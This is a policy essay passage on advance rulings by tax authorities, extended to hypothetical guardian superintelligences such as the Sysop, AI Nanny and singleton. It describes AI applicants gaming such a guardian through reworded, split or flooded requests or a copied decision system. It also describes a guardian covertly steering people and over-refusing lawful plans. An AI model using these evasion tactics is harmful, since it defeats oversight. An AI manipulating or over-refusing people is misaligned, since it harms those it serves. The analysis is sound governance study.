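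Germany's finance ministry says AI will only assist and a human case worker will make the final decision, heise's *Tax Office 2.0* reports. Singapore's tax authority has chosen not to rush its adoption of AI, according to one of its deputy commissioners, quoted by Wildan (2026) in *Tax Academy of Singapore*. *Governing with AI*, by the consultancy Grant Thornton, reports that France requires a person to approve messages drafted by AI and that South Korea passes sensitive chatbot questions to staff. *The challenges of implementing AI-based solutions in tax authorities' decision-making processes*, a sponsored article in International Tax Review, calls for a ban on fully automated binding rulings.

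A human signature makes a ruling more reliable only if the signer has reviewed it carefully. Marius Kohl signed Luxembourg's rulings himself, often on the day the request arrived. An official who receives many well-written AI drafts each day may be tempted to sign them just as quickly.

### A prediction is not a promise

Aidid and Alarie quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact." Someone who relies on an excellent prediction can still be penalized if it turns out to be wrong. A binding ruling shifts most of that risk to the authority.

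The difference matters most when the penalty is large. The plan from the earlier example is worth 10 and has a 30 percent chance of being forbidden, and detection is certain. Suppose a free prediction is correct for 90 percent of lawful plans and 90 percent of forbidden ones. Plans predicted to be lawful then make up 66 percent of the total, and about one in 22 of them is forbidden. The ruling in the last column costs 1 and is always correct. Each figure is the applicant's average gain from making the best use of the answer.

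| Penalty | No answer | Free prediction | Binding ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 50 | 0 | 5.1 | 6 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The free prediction is as good as the ruling when the penalty is 20, but it is useless at a penalty of 500, because the applicant drops the plan even after a favorable answer. Someone who dislikes risk would drop it at a lower penalty. Better predictions would help, but even at 99 percent accuracy, a large enough penalty would make the applicant drop the plan.

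An authority can turn a machine's prediction into a promise by adopting it as its own answer. The machine doesn't have to be perfect, but the authority must accept the consequences of its mistakes or impose them on the public. Those consequences are smallest for questions on which a program can be tested thoroughly, and for promises that waive only the penalty. For example, the IRS could promise not to penalize anyone who answered the tax program's questions truthfully and followed the result. The salesman might still owe tax on the cost of his degree, but he wouldn't owe a penalty.

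## Could a guardian AI give advance rulings without being manipulated?

A few writers have imagined an AI powerful enough to prevent certain harms everywhere while leaving people free in other ways. They were worried about war and runaway technology rather than overcompliance, but their proposals describe what such an AI would reserve for itself and, to some extent, how people would learn its limits.

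### The Sysop, the AI Nanny and the singleton

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "Sysop" (short for system operator), a superintelligent AI that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. It would do whatever people asked unless the request broke its citizenship rules. For example, it would refuse to kill someone, give a person more than their share of the solar system's resources, or upgrade someone's mind against their will.

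Yudkowsky had two reasons for expecting a guardian AI. If many superintelligent AIs each ran a separate society, one would eventually attack the rest. And if every society had perfect defenses, nobody could rescue people whose own society tortured them.

Yudkowsky adds that the Sysop could be invisible to people who dislike interference. A man could do anything he liked with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, and uses it only to show that an all-powerful AI needn't meddle.

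*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes a weaker, temporary guardian. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its main purpose would be to hold off the Singularity, here meaning the arrival of AI vastly more intelligent than people, until humanity knows how to make it go well. It would also help end disease and scarcity, and prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. A later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would hold off the Singularity forever.

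Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a broader category, the singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or an AI. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent AI in this position might be almost undetectable in daily life and only enforce some background conditions, such as security.

| Proposal | What the AI reserves for itself | How people would learn what it permits |
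|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Enforcing the citizenship rules throughout the solar system | It refuses a request or blocks an act |
| AI Nanny | Preventing technologies that threaten its work, and helping to end disease and scarcity | Goertzel doesn't explain, but people can suggest that it has misread its goals |
| Singleton | Its own supremacy and control over major matters such as taxation and territory | Bostrom doesn't explain |

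None of the three describes a way to ask in advance whether a plan is permitted. This gap would matter most under the AI Nanny, because people could hardly tell which technologies might threaten its work. A team designing a faster computer chip might drop the project to be safe.

In a March 2001 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, the critic Jim Fehlinger asked whether the Sysop would allow people to leave it behind, alone or by unanimous agreement. Yudkowsky replied that people could leave if a catastrophe made the arrangement unworkable, which he thought totally implausible. Otherwise, he said, the AI would decide whether the world still needed a Sysop.

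It may be impossible to build any of these AIs safely. The wiki entry *nanny ai* cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's argument that building a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully benevolent superintelligence. Yudkowsky himself now urges a global ban on superintelligence, according to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025).

The rest of this section assumes that someone has built a guardian with the intended goals and that it usually judges risks correctly. The section extrapolates from courts, tax offices and regulators to an AI that doesn't exist, and its conclusions don't come from Yudkowsky, Goertzel or Bostrom.

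### Blocking instead of punishing

A guardian could punish people after they break a rule, as courts do, or it could stop them from breaking it, as in the laser example. This choice greatly affects overcompliance.

In the earlier example, a person dropped a plan worth 10 because there was a 30 percent chance that the law forbade it. The person couldn't ask first, and a violation was certain to be detected and bring a sanction of 50. Now suppose the guardian blocks forbidden plans but doesn't punish people for trying them. The person gains 10 if the plan is permitted and loses nothing if it isn't, so trying has an expected value of 7. Nobody has a reason to give up a lawful plan, because they can get a ruling by trying it, without risking a loss.

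The result changes if a blocked attempt is costly. If it costs d, trying is worth

(1 − p)B − pd = 7 − 0.3d

| Cost of a blocked attempt (d) | Value of trying | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | Tries |
| 10 | 4 | Tries |
| 20 | 1 | Tries |
| 30 | −2 | Drops the plan |

Overcompliance returns once the cost passes about 23. A company that spends two years building a factory would lose a lot if the guardian stopped it on opening day. The guardian could step in sooner, but it would have to judge the plan from early preparations, and the same equipment often has both lawful and unlawful uses.

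Records of blocked attempts may also lead people to stay well away from the limit, even when the attempt itself carries no penalty, if the guardian uses those records to watch them more closely or tells their employers.

So a guardian that blocks would hardly need to give advance rulings on cheap, quick acts, but rulings would still help with expensive plans. A free and accurate ruling is worth 7 in every row of the table, because the person learns the answer before spending anything.

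If a guardian blocks an action instead of punishing it afterward, people who think it has misread its own rules can't prove it by going ahead, so they need some other way to challenge it. Freedman's conviction gave the Supreme Court a chance to strike down Maryland's film licensing procedure. If a guardian had blocked the showing, there would have been no conviction to overturn.

How people feel about the guardian also matters. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, a December 2001 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky argued that if a superintelligent AI has no wish to boss people around, its motives can protect them as reliably as a law of physics. He thought Gordon Worley's "Unix" version, in which no conscious mind enforces the rules, was less plausible but less likely to make people think of gods and tribal chiefs. He asked what difference it made except to human psychology.

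Psychology strongly affects overcompliance. Someone who believes that a powerful mind might take offense will stay well short of the limit, even if the guardian would never take offense. An automatic mechanism might frighten people less, but it would be worse at answering unusual questions.

### What changes when the authority is an AI?

The simplest reason Givati gives for not requesting a tax ruling is that the IRS will probably never examine the plan. That reason doesn't apply to a guardian that detects almost everything. If detection is certain and the sanction is 50, asking at a cost of 1 is better than acting without an answer when the chance that the guardian forbids the plan is above 2.5 percent. Asking also wouldn't draw attention to the plan, because the guardian would notice it anyway.

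The guardian could also answer at almost no cost, which would help small charities and hobbyists most. But fees also limit manipulation, because anyone who can ask for free can keep submitting versions of a plan until one is approved. At the IRS's standard fee, submitting 100 versions would cost $4.37 million.

An advance ruling usually protects applicants only if the facts they gave are true, but a guardian with good sensors could measure many of those facts itself. An honest person who forgot to mention something would then be less likely to lose their protection, and lying would rarely work. The guardian couldn't observe what the applicant would do next year, so it would have to approve the plan as described and step in if the applicant did something more dangerous.

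The applicants might also be capable AIs. An AI could write thousands of descriptions of the same plan and learn from each answer which wording works best. If it obtained a copy of the guardian's decision system, it could practice without the guardian knowing, much as banks tested mortgage pools on the rating agencies' models. In the criminal law study, misleading material changed most of GPT-5.2's answers, so a guardian shouldn't rely on an applicant's description. It should decide from facts it has checked, using a standard form that leaves little room for persuasion.

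Goertzel expects the AI Nanny, his proposed guardian, to stay ahead of anyone trying to outsmart it, and compares it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison fails if an applicant is nearly as intelligent as the guardian. The AI Nanny could become especially vulnerable because Goertzel gives it a strong inhibition against rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would therefore have to prevent others from building AIs that could outwit it, so AI researchers might face the broadest and least certain prohibition.

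None of these technical advantages solves the problem that no higher court could make the guardian keep its word. Bostrom notes that a singleton could last forever if it could suppress every internal challenge. Goertzel answers only "Oops" when he considers what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw just after people switched on the AI Nanny and could no longer undo the mistake.

### How many times may someone ask?

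Suppose the guardian wrongly permits a forbidden plan 1 percent of the time, and each new assessment is independent of the last. The chance of at least one wrong permission in n assessments is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a guardian has a 1 percent chance of wrongly approving a forbidden plan in each independent assessment, the chance of at least one approval is about 10 percent after ten assessments and 63 percent after 100. An AI applicant could ask 100 times in a few seconds. If one favorable answer were enough, the guardian would permit most forbidden plans whose owners asked that often.

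So the guardian's first ruling on a plan has to stand unless the facts change. It must apply however the applicant words the request, and it must apply to everyone, or an applicant could have 100 friends each ask once.

A strict rule against asking again would also make wrong refusals permanent. Suppose the guardian wrongly refuses 5 percent of lawful plans. The table shows how different procedures affect both kinds of mistake.

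| Procedure | Forbidden plans permitted | Lawful plans refused |
|---|---|---|
| One assessment | 1% | 5% |
| One assessment and one appeal | 2% | 0.25% |
| Up to 100 assessments | 63% | Almost none |
| Two assessments that must both be favorable, and one appeal on the same terms | 0.02% | About 1% |

A single appeal prevents most wrong refusals and raises the rate of wrong permissions by only one percentage point. The last procedure produces fewer wrong refusals and fewer wrong permissions than a single assessment. It needs up to four assessments, which would be a lot of work for a human authority but little for a guardian.

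These results depend on the assessments being independent, and four assessments from the same AI probably wouldn't be. Using differently built systems would help, though systems with similar training could still make the same mistake.

### Dividing a dangerous plan into safe steps

A guardian whose only goal is to prevent certain harms would have a reason to refuse almost everything, because that goal gives no weight to the activities people lose. Like the bank that turns away an aid payment, it loses nothing by refusing something useful. It could be excessively cautious even without the rigidity and micromanagement of a human bureaucracy, which Bostrom warns against assuming an AI singleton would have.

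Its designers could deal with this by setting a risk limit below which it must permit a plan. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of serious harm. (That would be far too high for a disaster such as a pandemic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) Someone with a riskier plan could then divide it into five steps, each with an independent risk of 0.4 percent. Every step would pass, but the whole plan would carry a risk of

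1 − 0.996⁵ ≈ 2 percent

That is twice the limit. To prevent this, the guardian must add up the risk across linked requests. The first two steps together carry a risk of about 0.8 percent and would pass. The third would bring the total to about 1.2 percent, so the guardian would refuse it.

The hard part is deciding which requests are linked. If the guardian counted only requests from the same person, five people could each submit one step of the same plan. If it counted everyone's requests together, strangers would use up each other's allowance and people would rush to apply first. The guardian would do better to link steps that share a purpose or would be pointless without each other, as American courts do with tax schemes.

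Adding up the individual risks can also miss the danger, because five machine parts may each be harmless but form a weapon when assembled. The guardian would therefore have to consider what someone could do with everything it had already approved.

Honest planners could avoid an unpleasant surprise at the third step by describing the whole project at the start, but researchers often don't know what that step will be until they see the results of the second. They need to know how much of their allowance remains, and the guardian could tell them after each approval.

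### What the safeguards cost

Giving reasons for a ruling helps honest people correct their plans, but it also helps others find the limits of what the guardian will approve. Suppose the guardian refuses a chemical plant because its storage tank could leak into a river. An honest owner would build a stronger tank, but a dishonest owner would try to hide the tank's weakness.

The guardian can give this reason safely if it can inspect the tank. In the earlier example of strategic classification, raising the cost of each false point from 4 to 100 would cut the possible exaggeration from 2.5 points to 0.1. The guardian could then explain its standard and withhold only how it detects cheating. It might also have to withhold its reasons when they would teach people to cause the harm.

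Checking facts requires surveillance. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* argued that an all-knowing ruler AI would have to handle about as much information as everyone else combined, so society would have to limit its growth or spend most of its resources monitoring itself. Someone who replied doubted that this would necessarily happen. A guardian concerned with only a few harms would have less to track, but it might still have to watch many harmless activities to find the dangerous ones.

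A guardian would need most of this surveillance even if it gave no rulings, because it has to detect forbidden acts in order to block them. A less intrusive guardian might monitor only a few essential materials and machines. It would then have less information about each plan, so applicants would have to disclose more and could mislead it more easily.

Linking requests is more intrusive than checking a single plan, since the guardian has to record who works with whom and what they asked. If people believe it will hold an old question against them, they'll stop asking. The guardian could reduce this fear by using the records only to keep its answers consistent and add up risks, and by deleting a project's records once the project could no longer contribute to a larger danger. But people would have no way to confirm it had done so.

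### Steering people through rulings

Even a guardian that nobody can manipulate might manipulate the people who ask. It could do this without lying or refusing a lawful plan.

*Free to Optimize*, a later blog post by Yudkowsky, gives an example of how subtle such control can be. A powerful AI makes sure you end up with at least $1 million. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250. On one view, you did 99.975 percent of the work, but on another, your effort made no difference, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI that gave you $1 million regardless of what you earned would help you more but control you less, since every dollar you earned would add to the total.

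A guardian could similarly use rulings to steer companies' choices. Suppose a company has two lawful designs for a power station, and the guardian prefers the smaller one. It could approve the smaller design in a minute and the larger one after six months. It could also suggest a change it describes as minor that leads the company toward the smaller design. If the guardian could predict how the company would react, it could choose the outcome while appearing to leave the decision to the company.

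Bostrom mentions that a superintelligent singleton might increase the diversity within its domain if that served its goals. A well-meaning guardian might quickly approve an unusual project to increase diversity. The applicant might be grateful, but the guardian would still be influencing a decision it had supposedly left to people.

Goertzel would give the AI Nanny a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance. That protects the majority more than the person asking for a ruling. Most people wouldn't care if the guardian delayed one company's power station, and they might be pleased if it discouraged an unpopular religious group.

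A better safeguard would be to limit what the guardian may consider. It would assess only whether the plan risks one of the listed harms, give the same answer to everyone who presents the same facts, and spend the same time on similar requests. It would suggest changes only when asked, and then offer several.

Outsiders could test this by submitting pairs of plans that differ only in some irrelevant way, such as the applicant's politics, and comparing the answers and delays. A difference would be evidence of steering, but finding none would prove much less, because an intelligent guardian might recognize the test.

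In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky prefers to avoid individual treatment. He expects people to pray to anything that resembles a god, but notes that they don't pray to gravity to spare their airplanes. They know gravity has no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build accordingly. He therefore suggests that a powerful AI could give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to plan around, and otherwise leave them alone.

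The risk of manipulation is a strong argument for safe harbors over rulings, because a general rule gives the guardian fewer chances to steer a particular person and applicants fewer chances to persuade the guardian. But a simple rule will be wrong for some unusual plans, and individual rulings exist to deal with those.

### One research project under three designs

A university team might want to develop a nasal vaccine from a weakened virus. The guardian forbids only work that could start a pandemic, and blocks such work when necessary. It doesn't punish anyone.

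The team has two designs. The more effective vaccine would be worth 80 but has a 30 percent chance of being forbidden. The less effective one would be worth 65 and is certainly permitted, though the team can't be sure of that unless the guardian says so. Either project costs 60, and the team would lose all of it if the guardian blocked the work near the end. Trying the more effective design without an answer is therefore worth

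0.7 × 80 − 60 = −4

The guardian could publish safe harbors and give no individual rulings. If the less effective design meets the published conditions, the team chooses it and gains 5. There is a 70 percent chance that the guardian would have allowed the better vaccine the team gave up.

Another arrangement has no safe harbors, but the guardian gives accurate, free rulings on request. The team asks about the more effective design first and gains 20 if the guardian permits it. If the guardian refuses, the team asks about the other design and gains 5. The average gain is 15.5, but the team has to wait for answers and reveal its plans, even for the design that raises no concern.

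A third arrangement combines safe harbors with rulings, and the guardian's silence counts as permission after a fixed period, such as ten days. The average gain is the same, but the team can start the less effective design at once and waits at most ten days for an answer about the more effective one.

| | Safe harbors only | Rulings only | Both, with silence as permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain for the team | 5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
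| Longest wait | None | No limit | Ten days |
| Who has to describe their plans | Nobody | Anyone who wants to be sure | Those outside the safe harbors who want to be sure |
| Main form of manipulation | Meeting the conditions without being safe | Rewording or splitting requests | Rewording, splitting, or sending too many requests to answer |
| Guardian's chance to steer individuals | Small | Large | Moderate |

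Treating silence as permission is risky when applicants can be AIs. A guardian could work much faster than the European Commission's staff, but an applicant could send it millions of requests, hoping a dangerous one would go unanswered. If the guardian broke down, every pending plan would soon be permitted. The guardian could reduce both risks by limiting how many requests each applicant can have open, and by extending the deadline once if it told the applicant what still needed checking.

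For research that could start a pandemic, even a small chance of accidental approval may be too much, so the guardian should keep the power to stop the work after the deadline. But if the team had to bear the loss, it could not rely on the guardian's silence as approval. The guardian could promise to repay what the team had honestly spent, which an AI with as many resources as the Sysop could easily afford.

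The combined arrangement seems best for this team as long as the guardian judges plans accurately and doesn't steer the team. It also lets people go ahead without asking, so a voluntary ruling doesn't turn into required permission. If people have good reason to distrust the guardian's individual decisions, they may be better off with safe harbors alone. The team would lose an average of 10.5 and the public might get a less effective vaccine, but everyone could read the same conditions and check whether the guardian followed them.
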